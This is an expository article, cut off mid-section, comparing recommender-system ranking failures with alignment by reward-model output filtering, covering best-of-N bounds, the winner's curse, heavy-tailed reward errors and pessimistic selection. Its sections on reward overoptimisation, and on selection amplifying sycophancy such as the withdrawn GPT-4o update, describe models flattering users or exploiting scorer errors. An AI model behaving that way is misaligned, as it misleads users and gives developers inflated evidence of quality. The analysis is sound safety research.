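# What Recommender-System Ranking Failures Predict for Alignment by Output Filtering

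## Recommenders and output filters as two versions of one pipeline

A recommender system is software that picks a few items for a person out of a collection too large to look through. Recommenders choose the posts in a social media feed, the next song on a streaming service and the videos on YouTube's home page. For large recommenders, engineers fit a statistical model to records of what people clicked, watched or bought. The model estimates how each user would respond to each item, and the system shows the items with the highest estimates.

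Developers can handle the output of a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in much the same way. The language model writes several replies to a prompt, a second model predicts how highly people would rate each one, and the user sees only the reply with the highest score. This is one method of alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its designers and users intend. Researchers have studied at length several ways that recommenders went wrong, and those failures may help predict what happens when developers select language-model outputs by score. How much they help depends on how closely the two pipelines match.

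### YouTube's two stages

Covington and Adams (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, described a system of two neural networks in a row. The first does candidate generation, a cheap search that cuts millions of videos down to hundreds. It turns the user's watch history, searches and location into a list of numbers u, and it holds a list of the same length, v_i, for every video i. The network then models the probability that the user's next watch is video i as

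P(i | user, context) = exp(v_i · u) / Σ_j exp(v_j · u)

The dot product v_i · u is large when the two lists point the same way. The denominator sums over every video in the collection, so it is the same for each video and doesn't affect their ranking. When somebody opens the page, the system can skip that sum and just find the videos with the largest dot products, which it can do approximately within tens of milliseconds.

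The second network, the ranker, scores only a few hundred videos, so it can use many more features of each video and the user. It predicts how long the user would watch each video and sorts the videos by that prediction. The user sees a few videos from the top of the list.

*Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* describes training decisions that directly affect how the system can fail. The engineers trained the candidate generator on completed watches instead of thumbs-up ratings and survey answers, because watches were more plentiful by orders of magnitude. They included every watch on YouTube, even of videos embedded on other websites. If they had used only watches that followed a recommendation, new videos would hardly have surfaced, and the system would have too heavily favoured what it already recommended.

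The engineers also found a case where the network succeeded at the wrong task. Someone who has just searched for "taylor swift" will most likely watch something from the results page, so a network given the search will correctly predict those videos. But a home page that repeated the user's last search results performed very poorly. The engineers had to discard the order of events and scramble the search words so that the network could no longer use this shortcut. Predicting the next watch was a proxy, a measurable quantity that a system optimises in place of the one that matters.

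The design is still in use. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), the social network X released the source code of its "For You" feed in January 2026. X says the feed gathers posts from accounts the user follows and from elsewhere, predicts the probability of various kinds of engagement with each post, and ranks the posts by a weighted combination of those predictions.

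### LaMDA's filter and ranking

Google published the design of a chatbot built along the same lines in 2022. LaMDA was a family of dialogue models with up to 137 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a neural network. As Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022), in *LaMDA*, explain, the model first wrote a set of candidate replies. It then estimated how safe each one was, and a threshold filter, a rule that discards every response scoring below a fixed value, removed the ones that fell short. The system ranked the survivors by

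3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

and returned the top one. Each P is the model's estimate that human raters would give the reply that label. The triple weight on sensibleness has no theory behind it; the developers found that it worked well on all their measures.

Suppose one candidate is certain to make sense but is so generic that it earns nothing for specificity or interestingness, and so scores 3. A second has a 0.9 chance of seeming sensible, 0.8 of seeming specific and 0.4 of seeming interesting, so it wins with 3.9 (3 × 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.4). The last two terms guard against generic replies, which can score well on sensibleness alone. A trivial program that answers every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "Ok" scored 70% on sensibleness, ahead of some large dialogue models.

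The labels came from crowdworkers, who rated replies from 6,400 conversations for quality and from another 8,000 for safety. Five people judged each reply for quality, and a label counted when at least three agreed. The ranking formula did not depend on whether users came back or kept typing. Thoppilan and colleagues explicitly distinguished the interesting replies they wanted from replies that draw the user into further interaction.

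Before this fine-tuning, LaMDA generated 16 candidates for each reply and ranked them by their length and their likelihood under the model. The ratio of candidates to outputs is a poor measure of how selective either system is. YouTube narrows millions of videos to a few, while LaMDA chose one reply from only 16, but those 16 came from a model that already puts most of its probability on passable English.

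### How a reward model learns from comparisons

LaMDA's scorers learned from yes-or-no labels. The more usual scorer today is a reward model, which gives a response a single score after training on human preference data. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The standard way to turn such choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry formula, which Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Alignment as Retriever Optimization*, set beside its relatives from search-engine ranking. For a prompt x and responses A and B,

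P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

Here r is the score. Equal scores give A an even chance. A lead of one point gives it about 73%, and a lead of two points about 88%.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people made as probable as possible, by minimising the sum of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over all the comparisons. A pair adds about 0.13 to the sum if the model scores the winner two points above the loser, and about 2.13 if it scores the winner two points below, so confident mistakes have the most influence on how the model is adjusted. This is YouTube's formula with two options instead of millions, since σ(a − b) equals exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)).

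The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to the score of every response to one prompt changes none of its predictions. Comparisons within a prompt therefore do not establish what a score of 3 means from one prompt to the next. This does not affect choosing the best of several answers to a single prompt, but it can make a threshold filter unreliable. The same cut-off may be lenient for medical questions and harsh for jokes unless the developers calibrate it separately. LaMDA avoided this problem because its safety score estimated the probability of a label.

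### Three uses of a reward model

Developers can apply the finished scorer while the user waits for a reply. In best-of-N, they sample N responses from a language model, called the base model, and return the one that the reward model scores highest. This requires N generations per answer and leaves the base model unchanged. It can only return responses that the base model wrote, so it depends on coverage, meaning how much probability the base model already gives to good responses. Jin and colleagues drew repeated samples from a 7-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems and counted a success if any sample was right. The success rate rose with the number of samples, much as a document search engine is more likely to find a relevant passage when it returns more passages. This success rate measures whether the samples include a right answer, not whether a scorer can pick it out.

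Developers can also use the scorer to choose what the language model learns from. In the training method that Jin and colleagues propose, the language model writes ten responses to a prompt, the reward model ranks them, and training shifts the language model towards the higher-ranked ones. The next round starts from the updated model and keeps the old responses in the pool. LaMDA's developers ran their scorers over 2.5 million turns of existing dialogue, kept 800,000 rated safe, sensible, specific and interesting, and trained the model on those.

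Reinforcement learning is the remaining use. Here the model writes responses during training and the reward model's scores push its behaviour up or down directly. The usual aim is to maximise

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the model in training, π_ref is the model it started from, and KL measures how far the first has drifted from the second. The exact solution gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β). Every response keeps its starting probability times a factor that grows with its score, and a small β makes the factor steep. In this idealised form, reinforcement learning is a soft kind of selection. A response that the starting model would never write still has probability zero afterwards.

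In early 2025, Jin and colleagues called it prevalent for language models to generate one response and return it, which would make best-of-N a minority practice. Their remark is about language models in general, not a survey of what particular deployed assistants do internally. Where an assistant generates only one response, a reward model can influence it only through training. Jin and colleagues compare preference training to a common technique in search, where engineers train a first stage that uses little compute to imitate a second stage that uses more. An experiment on best-of-N is therefore evidence about such an assistant only to the extent that training and reply-time selection have similar effects.

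Recommender engineers now use the same technique. In *Gryphon-v2*, Lipkina, Ulianova and colleagues (2026) trained a music recommender for Yandex using a larger "teacher" ranker that needed too much computation to run for every listener. The recommender generated candidates, the teacher scored them, and the recommender learned to reproduce the scores. *Gryphon-v2* likens the teacher to a reward model. In a live test, the recommender replaced more than 15 candidate generators and the rankers behind them, and the number of active users rose by 1.41%.

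### The four failures

Selection bias is the error that arises when a system gets feedback only on what it showed. A video that nobody saw has no watches, so the data can't reveal whether users would have wanted it. YouTube partly corrected for this by using watches from outside its own recommendations.

A feedback loop is a cycle in which past selections become the data that shape later ones. Selection bias can cause harm in a single round of training, but a feedback loop needs at least two rounds, and a small early error may grow with each one.

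Diversity collapse is a fall in the variety of what a system shows or generates, and it can be measured for each user or across users. A music service might give one listener only jazz and another only metal, so variety is low for each listener but high across listeners. A chatbot could do the reverse, having wide-ranging conversations with each user but suggesting the same name to everyone who asks what to call a story's heroine. In *What are you optimizing for?*, Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell mention a Dutch news publisher that tracked the share of its articles that the recommender showed to anyone. This measures variety across users, but would not reveal whether any single reader's selection was narrow.

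The last failure concerns engagement proxies, which are drawn from user behaviour such as clicks, watch time or return visits. Early recommenders that optimised clicks rewarded catchy titles over good content. Several companies switched to the time a reader spends on a page, but Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell warn that moving from clicks to time in the app may reduce clickbait while increasing addiction. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (2026) attributes the problem to the signal itself, because behaviour recorded in bulk mostly reflects fast, emotional reactions. A model trained on it learns what people react to, which can differ from their stated preference, meaning what they say they want when asked. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) asks what a social media recommender should optimise instead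 of engagement, and points out that a system built on optimisation needs some target. One candidate is a reward model trained on people's considered judgements.

### Matching parts and differences

Jin and colleagues map the language model onto the first stage of a search engine and the reward model onto the second. The architectures are also similar. A language model uses a dot product to score each possible next token, as YouTube's candidate generator does to score videos. Reward models usually read the prompt and response together, just as second-stage rankers in search usually read the query and document together. The parts correspond as follows.

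| Part | YouTube, 2016 | LaMDA, 2022 | Best-of-N with a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of options | Millions of existing videos | Any text the model can write | Any text the base model can write |
| Candidate generation | Search that leaves hundreds | Sampling of candidate replies | Sampling of N responses |
| Scorer | Ranker that predicts watch time | Safety and quality scores from the same model | Reward model |
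| Source of the scorer's training data | Users' viewing | Crowdworkers' labels | Human choices between pairs |
| What the score depends on | Video, user and context | Conversation and reply | Prompt and response |
| Selection rule | Top few | Safety threshold, then the top one | Top one |
| What the user receives | A list | One reply | One response |

Recommenders and output filters differ most obviously in the options they choose from. A recommender chooses from a catalogue, and a popular video collects thousands of reactions that can correct a mistaken score. A generated response is often unique, so nobody has reacted to it before and the scorer has to judge it entirely by its likeness to other text. Drawing more samples also gives the scorer more chances to rate a bad response too highly. Recommenders have moved some way towards generation, and *TGR* (2026), from Tencent, describes an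 industry-wide shift from separate stages to models that generate the recommendations directly. But these models generate codes for items, and in Gryphon-v2 the search can only complete codes that belong to something in the catalogue, so the worst it can do is recommend the wrong item.

The training signal also differs. YouTube's recommender learned from what people did while relaxing, whereas reward models learn from people asked to compare two answers. This appears to remove engagement as a proxy, but it replaces the user with a rater, who may never have needed the answer and may not check whether it is true. Keeping users' reactions out of training is a policy that developers can drop. OpenAI did so when it added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training of a GPT-4o update, which it withdrew in April 2025 for sycophancy, or flattery at the expense of accuracy.

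YouTube's score depends on the user, whereas the reward model in the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for the user and so gives an answer the same score for everyone. If raters prefer long answers with bullet points, every user gets more of them, including those who would have chosen otherwise. This threatens variety across users more directly than a personal score does, since a personal score can narrow what one user sees while the whole audience still sees a wide range.

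Recommenders also usually show a list. A viewer who dislikes the first video can choose the third, and that choice gives the system information about both. TGR's engineers argue that the quality of a list depends on how its items go together, which a ranker that scores each item alone cannot take into account. A list also lets designers include something different on purpose. A chatbot that returns one answer has no room for such an alternative. The user can object or ask again, but normally never learns what the discarded answers were.

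The most important difference is probably whether the system has a feedback loop in which it learns from the results of its own selections, and this varies among language-model systems. The Yandex recommender takes in recent listening data while it runs, and its engineers refresh the teacher daily, so the scorer keeps learning from the results of earlier selections. Plain best-of-N feeds nothing the user sees back into either model. The repeated training of Jin and colleagues has only half of the recommender's loop, because the language model learns from its own selected responses each round while the reward model stays fixed. To reproduce the full loop, developers would have to retrain the reward model on reactions to responses it had selected.

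### When a failure counts as the same

In *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area* (2019), Ivan Vendrov and Jeremy Nixon made an early case for learning about alignment from recommenders. They argued that recommenders and far more capable future AI share technical problems, such as making good use of scarce human feedback, and that work on systems with so many users would quickly show which ideas fail. They guessed that aligning recommenders would solve 1–10% of the larger alignment problem, but said they had very low confidence in such numbers. In 2021 they added that the evidence for concrete harms from recommenders was quite weak. Stray, Adler and Hadfield-Menell argued that recommender designers should, in turn, borrow methods from alignment research.

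A language-model system shares a recommender's failure only if the same mechanism causes it. Shared problems make the comparison worth trying, but they do not show that the mechanism is the same. Suppose a chatbot tells nearly everyone the same joke. This looks like diversity collapse, but the base model may already have been repeating that joke before any scoring. Attributing the repetition to selection requires comparing the responses before and after selection. For selection bias, the scorer's errors must come from missing feedback on responses that nobody was shown. A feedback loop requires repeated rounds in which the system's own selections cause the change, ideally alongside a control that gets fresh data. People who deliberately word requests to evade a safety filter expose a different kind of weakness, because they are searching for its errors.

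The engagement-proxy failure needs the most care to identify, because nearly any disappointing result of optimisation can be mistaken for it. Under strong selection, the score of a reward model trained on paid raters' judgements can keep rising while the true quality of the responses falls. This overoptimisation is a proxy failure, but the proxy is raters' judgement, which may not go wrong for the same reasons as a recommender's clicks. The recommender failure has recurred only where developers optimise a signal from users' own behaviour and the result is worse by users' stated preferences or by some other measure of what is good for them.

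## What theory says about one round of selection

A single round of selection is the easiest case to analyse. A fixed candidate generator proposes options, a fixed scorer picks one, and nobody retrains either on the result. This rules out feedback loops, but it is enough to work out how the scorer's mistakes affect what the user gets and whether drawing more candidates makes the damage worse.

### Splitting the loss between the stages

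Theorists measure a system's shortfall by its regret, the difference in value between the best option available and the one the system chose. Hron, Krauth and colleagues (2021), in *On component interactions in two-stage recommender systems*, split the regret of a recommender like this:

total regret = (best item overall − best candidate) + (best candidate − item shown)

Suppose the best video on a site would be worth 10 to a viewer, the best candidate is worth 8, and the ranker shows one worth 7. Candidate generation has lost 2 and the ranker has lost 1. The equation is just arithmetic, so it also holds for best-of-N.

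In best-of-N, the loss from candidate generation depends on coverage, the probability that at least one sample is good. If the base model writes a good response with probability p, coverage with N samples is 1 − (1 − p)^N. For p = 1%, that is 15% with 16 samples and 63% with 100. The ranker's loss corresponds to reward-model error, which matters when the samples include a good response but the reward model scores a worse one higher. Drawing more samples tends to shift the loss from coverage to the reward model.

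Hron and colleagues saw the same shift in a test on Amazon product data. With few candidate generators, most of the regret came from candidate generation, and as they added generators it moved to the ranker. Even generators that pick items at random help if there are enough of them. If one item in ten is ideal, ten random picks from separate parts of the catalogue include an ideal item about 65% of the time.

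Large recommenders often run several candidate generators side by side, each searching its own pool of items, and engineers commonly train each one separately to predict users' responses. In their main theorem, Hron and colleagues prove that this can fail however much data the system collects. In their simplest example, three items are worth 1/4, 1/2 and 1. One generator can offer only the item worth 1/4. The other chooses between the remaining two, but it has too few features for each item, and in those features the item worth 1/4 is the exact opposite of the item worth 1. If engineers train this generator on all three items, its best fit values the top item at 3/8, so it proposes the item worth 1/2 and the top item never reaches the ranker. Even a perfect ranker would then earn 1/2 every time, whereas picking among the three items at random would earn 0.58 on average.

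Training each generator only on its own pool fixes the problem in this example, but Hron and colleagues construct another in which that method fails and training on everything works. In both examples, the failing method's regret grows in proportion to the number of recommendations, as it would under random choice. They found no such problem with training the ranker separately, provided its guarantees hold for any candidates it might receive.

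The examples use linear models and pools chosen to cause the failure, and on the Amazon data a system that learned its own division into pools mostly beat a random division. The theorem doesn't carry over to best-of-N, because best-of-N draws every candidate from one model that can in principle write anything. But best-of-N also separates generating candidates from scoring them, so the people who train a base model may not be aiming at what the reward model will later score.

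### The winner's curse

Even if the samples include good responses, the selected response's score will be too high on average, because the top score usually reflects both quality and luck. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes this problem for analysts who rank projects by estimated value. Its simplest case, quoted in the online encyclopedia entry *Optimizer's curse*, has three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option should expect its value to fall short of the estimate by 0.85.

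When responses differ in quality, write the score as U = V + X, where V is true quality and X is the scorer's error. Let V and X be independent, each following a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add, so U has a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.77, so the winning score averages 1.77 × 1.41 = 2.50. Quality and error contribute equally to the spread of U, so a response's expected quality is half its score. The expected quality of the winner is therefore 1.25.

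A response drawn at random has an expected quality of 0, so selection helps, but only half as much as the scores suggest. If the errors had half the spread of quality, 80% of the winning score would reflect quality, and if they had twice the spread, only 20% would. The share that reflects quality is 1 / (1 + s²), where s is the spread of the errors divided by the spread of quality. Smith and Winkler corrected their simulated figures in 2007 and still found that disappointment shrinks as the true values move further apart.

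In this model the winner's curse doesn't lead to a worse choice, because halving every score would remove the exaggeration without changing the order of the responses. It does distort evaluation, because a developer who judges best-of-N by the reward model's own scores will report twice the true gain.

Choosing with one model and evaluating with another, trained on separate data, can still overstate the gains from selection. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that this can happen even when the models are accurate and well calibrated on past data. Both may share a systematic error, and selection favours the options which that error makes look better. In the paper's simulation of assigning refugees to cities, no assignment could beat chance, yet a standard model-based evaluation still produced an estimate of employment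 gains of around 60%. The same objection applies to checking one reward model against a second that learned from the same raters. Fresh human judgements of the selected responses are a safer check, though they inherit the raters' errors.

### When errors cancel the gain

If the scorer's errors are normally distributed, more samples always help a little. Whether this holds for other error distributions depends on how often the scorer makes enormous mistakes. A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential curve. Wealth is roughly heavy-tailed, so if two strangers own a billion dollars between them, one of them probably owns nearly all of it. Two strangers whose heights add up to four metres are probably both tall, because height isn't heavy-tailed.

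*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) applies this to the sum of quality and error. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The paper examines how average quality changes as a filter that passes only responses with U above a threshold t becomes stricter. If the errors are heavy-tailed and quality has a sufficiently lighter tail, an extreme score almost certainly comes from an extreme error, and the average quality of what passes falls back to the base model's average. If the errors have very light tails, as normal errors do, and quality has no upper limit, average quality rises without limit, although part of the selection effort is wasted on error. If quality is normally distributed and the errors have a tail that falls off exactly exponentially, average quality rises for a while and then levels off.

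A scorer can look excellent in ordinary use and still have this problem. For example, a scorer might measure quality perfectly except on one response in a thousand, where a glitch unrelated to quality adds a huge and widely varying amount to the score. Best-of-N then returns the best response if no sample triggers a glitch, and an essentially random one otherwise. The table compares the winner's expected quality under this scorer with that under the earlier scorer with normal errors. The last column is for a scorer whose errors tend to favour worse responses.

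| Responses drawn | Independent normal errors | Rare huge errors | Errors that favour worse responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.73 | 1.03 | −0.36 |
| 16 | 1.25 | 1.74 | −0.62 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 2.27 | −0.89 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 1.19 | −1.15 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 0.00 | −1.36 |

The glitchy scorer outperforms the other one up to 100 samples but is useless at 10,000. A developer who tested it at N = 16 would see no sign of this failure. Capping the score wouldn't help if every glitch reached the cap, because best-of-N would then pick at random among the glitched responses.

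The last column shows why the assumption of independence matters. Here the errors are normal, have twice the spread of quality, and have a correlation of −0.75 with quality. This might happen if raters rewarded confident padding that made answers worse. The winning score for 16 samples is still 2.50, as in the original example, but the expected quality is now −0.62. Light tails give no protection when the scorer systematically rewards the wrong thing. Kwa and colleagues say that real reward models seem to violate independence, so their reassuring theorem is the weaker guide to practice of the two.

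They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. A 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores for 16,000 short texts from a chat model were roughly normally distributed. A targeted search for sequences with extreme scores found only sequences with modest scores, and the chat model would almost never write them. These results are mildly good news, but the distribution of scores is only indirect evidence about the distribution of errors, and a sample of 16,000 is unlikely to contain a glitch that occurs once in 100,000 responses.

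Heavy tails would also undermine the KL penalty that developers use in reinforcement learning to keep a model near its starting point. Suppose a response that scores a million points appears once in 10,000 replies, which adds 100 to the average score. If the starting model wrote that response once in 100 million replies, the change would add less than 0.001 to the KL divergence. A model's average reward could therefore become very high while the quality of its ordinary replies stayed the same.

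### How selection changes the rate of a trait

Average quality is only one thing that selection changes. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derived a formula for the effect of best-of-N on any trait of a response. Let g equal 1 if a response has the trait and 0 if it doesn't. From here on, let U stand for the response's reward quantile, the share of the base model's responses to the same prompt that score no higher. Then

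rate after selection − rate before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

where Cov is the covariance over the base model's responses.

A given response is selected only if the other N − 1 samples all score lower, which has probability U^(N−1) when there are no ties. Any of the N samples could be the one selected, so best-of-N multiplies the probability of each response by N × U^(N−1). This factor averages 1 over all responses, so a trait unrelated to the score keeps its original rate. A trait becomes more common if responses that have it get larger factors on average than responses that don't.

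Suppose 20% of the base model's outputs have some trait, and those outputs are exactly the top 20% by score. The highest-scoring of N samples lacks the trait only if all N do, which has probability 0.8^N, so the trait's rate after selection is 59% at N = 4 and 97% at N = 16. If the trait is instead only more common among high scores, appearing in 30% of the top half and 10% of the bottom half, its rate rises to 29% at N = 4 and approaches 30% as N grows. With many samples, the rate approaches the trait's share among the very highest-scoring outputs, however common the trait was in the base model.

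That can make small tests misleading. Suppose the trait again appears in 20% of outputs, and these make up the bottom 18% and the top 2% of all responses by score. Best-of-4 cuts the rate from 20% to 8%, so the filter appears to suppress the trait, but best-of-16 raises it to 28% and best-of-100 to 87%. Averages over the base model's responses would not reveal this, because responses with the trait get lower reward-model scores on average.

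Shapira and colleagues developed the theory to explain sycophancy and proved a parallel result for reinforcement learning, where the weight is an exponential of the score. In both cases selection can amplify a preference but cannot create one, so the bias must already be in the learned reward. They trace the bias to people who favoured agreement when comparing responses. They also tested the account on language models and found that reward models favouring agreement were common.

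The same formula describes one way diversity can collapse. The trait could be a particular name for a story's heroine. If the reward model gives slightly higher scores to stories with that name, and they make up most of the top-scoring samples, best-of-N will return a story with that name to nearly everyone who makes the same request.

### Limits on the strength of selection

Since U is at most 1, the factor N × U^(N−1) is at most N, so best-of-N can make a response at most N times as likely as it was under the base model. A threshold filter that passes a fraction a of responses multiplies the probability of each passing response by 1/a and reduces the rest to zero. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) uses limits of this kind in its proofs because they also cap the damage that a scoring error can do.

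A recommender that shows one item in a million can make an item up to a million times as likely to appear as a random draw from the catalogue would. The next table gives the highest rate each rule could produce for a trait that starts at 1%, assuming the scorer ranks everything with the trait above everything without it.

| Selection rule | Largest multiplier | Highest possible rate |
|---|---|---|
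| Filter that passes 95% | 1.05 | 1.05% |
| Best-of-4 | 4 | 3.9% |
| Best-of-16 | 16 | 14.9% |
| Filter that passes 1% | 100 | 100% |
| One item in a million | 1,000,000 | 100% |

A filter that discards only the worst 5% of responses therefore differs greatly from a recommender, even if both use the same kind of learned score. In the normal model from earlier, it raises average quality by only 0.08 standard deviations. It can hardly make a bad trait more common, though it can do harm by removing valuable responses that score poorly. Recommender failures should predict least about lenient filters and more about best-of-N with a large N.

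The comparison somewhat exaggerates the difference, because much of a recommender's selection consists of excluding items the viewer would never have wanted, whereas a base model like LaMDA starts from mostly passable text. The limits N and 1/a describe only what the scorer can add to that starting point.

These limits also apply only to selection at reply time. Idealised reinforcement learning weights each response by exp(r/β), and the number of samples doesn't cap this weight. At β = 0.5, a five-point lead multiplies a response's odds against its rival by about 22,000. A developer who moves a reward model from the filter into training may be selecting thousands of times harder with it.

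### Is best-of-N a good rule?

Given these limits, theorists can ask how much a given scoring error can worsen the selected response, and whether another rule would reduce the harm. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, concluded that best-of-N is not the best available rule. They write ε² for the reward model's mean squared error over the base model's responses. They measure coverage by a number C, which compares the base model with an ideal policy and is large when coverage is poor. If the ideal policy writes only the base model's good responses, and these make up a share p of the base model's output, then C = 1/p.

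On a scale where quality runs from 0 to 1, and leaving out constants and logarithms, they prove that the expected loss of best-of-N is at most about

C / N + √N × ε

Here C / N is the loss from not finding a good response, and it falls as N grows. The other term, √N × ε, is the loss from selecting a response that the reward model overrates, and it rises with N. The square root comes from errors concentrated in rare responses. Suppose the reward model is perfect except on 1% of the base model's responses, which it overrates by 0.5. Then ε² is 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, and ε is only 0.05. But best-of-100 has a 63% chance of drawing at least one overrated response, and if one is selected, the loss is up to 0.5, which equals √100 × 0.05.

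A developer can choose N to balance the two sources of loss, and the loss is then proportional to ε^(2/3). Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N can do no better than this in the worst case. They also prove that every method must sometimes lose about √C × ε, and that one method achieves this rate. A better scorer therefore helps that method more than it helps best-of-N. Reducing ε to an eighth of its size reduces the worst-case loss to an eighth for that method, but only to a quarter for best-of-N. Best-of-N matches the better rate under a stricter kind of coverage, where no response is far more likely under the ideal policy than under the base model.

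Sriraman and Block (who worked on both papers) reached the opposite conclusion. They judge a method by its win rate, the probability that its response is better than a fresh response from the base model. They judge the reward model by its pairwise error, how often it puts two typical responses in the wrong order. They prove that, under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor.

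The two results are compatible because the papers make different assumptions about what matters. Huang and colleagues assume that each response has a true numerical value, that the reward model estimates this value closely, and that the goal is a high average. Sriraman and Block consider only how the responses rank. If one in every thousand of the base model's responses is superb, a system that never finds these responses may lose a great deal of average quality. But its win rate falls by at most a tenth of a percentage point, because the next-best responses already beat nearly everything else. The hard cases in the proof against best-of-N come from rare responses like these.

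Sriraman and Block argue that their assumptions are closer to practice. Developers train reward models on comparisons and often evaluate chatbots by comparisons, so nobody observes a numerical true value. They add that multiplying every score by ten would change the squared error without changing any of best-of-N's choices. They also point out that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, well-tuned best-of-N mostly outperformed the more complicated method, either in quality or in the number of samples needed.

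This argument is good for ordinary chat, where users probably care mainly about getting the better of two decent answers, but it is much less convincing for safety. The win rate counts a loss due to a fatal dosage error the same as a loss due to a slightly dull response, even though the error is far more harmful, whether or not raters put a number on the harm. When a filter is meant to prevent rare disasters, the average-value analysis and its warning about best-of-N are more relevant.

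The two papers agree that a large N is dangerous. Sriraman and Block's bound for best-of-N includes a penalty of roughly N times the pairwise error. If the reward model misorders one pair in a hundred, the bound gives no guarantee once N reaches 100. Both papers' bounds are worst-case, and a real reward model may do far better, but neither paper offers a way to find the safe N for a particular prompt in advance.

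### Pessimism

Recommender researchers faced a version of this problem before best-of-N became common, and one of their answers was to distrust scores based on little evidence. *Pessimistic Off-Policy Optimization for Learning to Rank* (Cief, Kveton and Kompan, 2022) gives the example of two restaurants, one averaging 5.0 from five reviews and the other 4.8 from a thousand. A system that ranks by the average picks the first, although the second seems the safer choice.

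Pessimism means ranking by a cautious estimate instead, usually the bottom of a confidence interval. For an item that n users saw and a share c of them clicked, one such estimate is

c − √(log(1/δ) / 2n)

where δ is the accepted chance that the true click rate is even lower. Set δ to 5%. An item shown once and clicked once has a click rate of 100% but a cautious estimate of −0.22. An item shown a thousand times and clicked five hundred times has a cautious estimate of 0.46, and wins easily.

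Jeunen and Goethals (2022), in *Pessimistic decision-making for recommender systems*, built this into a model that predicts clicks from features of the user and the item. The model also estimates its own uncertainty, and the system lowers the scores of items whose predictions are uncertain. Jeunen and Goethals presented this method as a treatment for the winner's curse. In simulations, it reliably improved recommendations. The benefit was largest in the conditions where selection bias is worst: when the old system had rarely varied what it showed, when there was little training data, and when there were many items to choose from.

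Pessimism works only because some scores are less certain than others. In the example where best-of-16 had a winning score of 2.50 and an expected quality of 1.25, every error had the same spread, so marking every response down by the same amount would not have changed which one won. Pessimism also suits a system that has to choose from old data and can't correct itself. A recommender that keeps learning while it runs often favours uncertain items instead, because showing them provides data on whether they are good.

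A freshly generated response has no reviews to count, so Huang and colleagues need another sign of uncertainty. They use how far a selection rule departs from the base model. The reward model is accurate on average over the base model's typical responses, so a rule that puts most of its weight on very rare ones is relying on scores that this average says little about. Their method penalises such departures with a quantity called the χ² divergence, which grows with the square of the multiplier applied to each response. The resulting rule gives each response a multiplier of

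max(0, (score − λ) / β)

where β sets the degree of caution and the method calculates λ so that the multipliers average 1. For example, let scores be spread evenly between 0 and 1 and set β to 0.02. Then λ is 0.8. Responses that score below 0.8 never appear, one that scores 0.9 becomes five times as likely, and one with a perfect score ten times as likely. To apply the rule, the system draws a batch of responses to estimate λ, then draws another batch and accepts each response with a probability proportional to its multiplier.

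The ceiling stays at ten whether the system draws a hundred samples or a million, whereas for best-of-N the ceiling is N. The method's guarantee therefore doesn't get worse as N grows, and with the right β it achieves the best possible rate of √C × ε. However, the right β depends on C and ε, and a developer may know neither.

The analogy with recommenders is close but incomplete. Jeunen and Goethals study uncertainty that arises because the old system rarely showed certain items, whereas Huang and colleagues take the reward model's error as given and don't model its cause. Reward models may go wrong on unusual responses because raters never saw any, which is the same selection bias that affects recommenders. But they may also go wrong because raters consistently misjudge such responses, which is a different problem that collecting more of the same ratings would not fix.

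Sriraman and Block propose a simpler form of caution, returning a random response from the top 1/M of the scores instead of the single highest. This is a strict threshold filter whose cut-off adapts to each prompt, so it needs no separate calibration for different kinds of question. Selection makes no response more than about M times as likely, however many samples the system draws. They prove the method optimal for win rate when M is well chosen, and they construct cases where the χ² method does far worse. But it treats everything above the cut-off as equally good, so if errors fill the top 1/M, the user gets one of them.

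## Theory and simulation of repeated selection and retraining

The limits on a single round of selection hold only while every round starts from the same users and the same base model. Two kinds of feedback loop break that condition, and either can run without the other. What people see can change what they want, so the system's next choices serve users whose tastes have changed. Developers can also retrain the system on outputs it selected earlier, so the next round starts from a changed model.

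### When showing an item changes the user's interest in it

*Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues, 2019) models how a user's tastes change. It represents the user's interest in an item, which can be a single video or a whole category, by a number μ that is positive for liking and negative for dislike. Each time the system shows the item, μ rises or falls by an amount that may depend on its current value and on chance. The paper calls an interest degenerate if μ eventually gets arbitrarily far from its starting value, and strongly degenerate if that distance tends to infinity.

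To isolate the user's part in this, they suppose that the system shows one item forever. Interest is then certain to degenerate if it always has some chance of rising further when it is above some threshold and of falling further when it is below. Even a coin-flip walk, up one for heads and down one for tails, meets these conditions. It eventually passes any bound, though it also keeps coming back. Strong degeneracy also requires that each step be limited in size and that interest, once extreme, move further out by at least some fixed amount on average.

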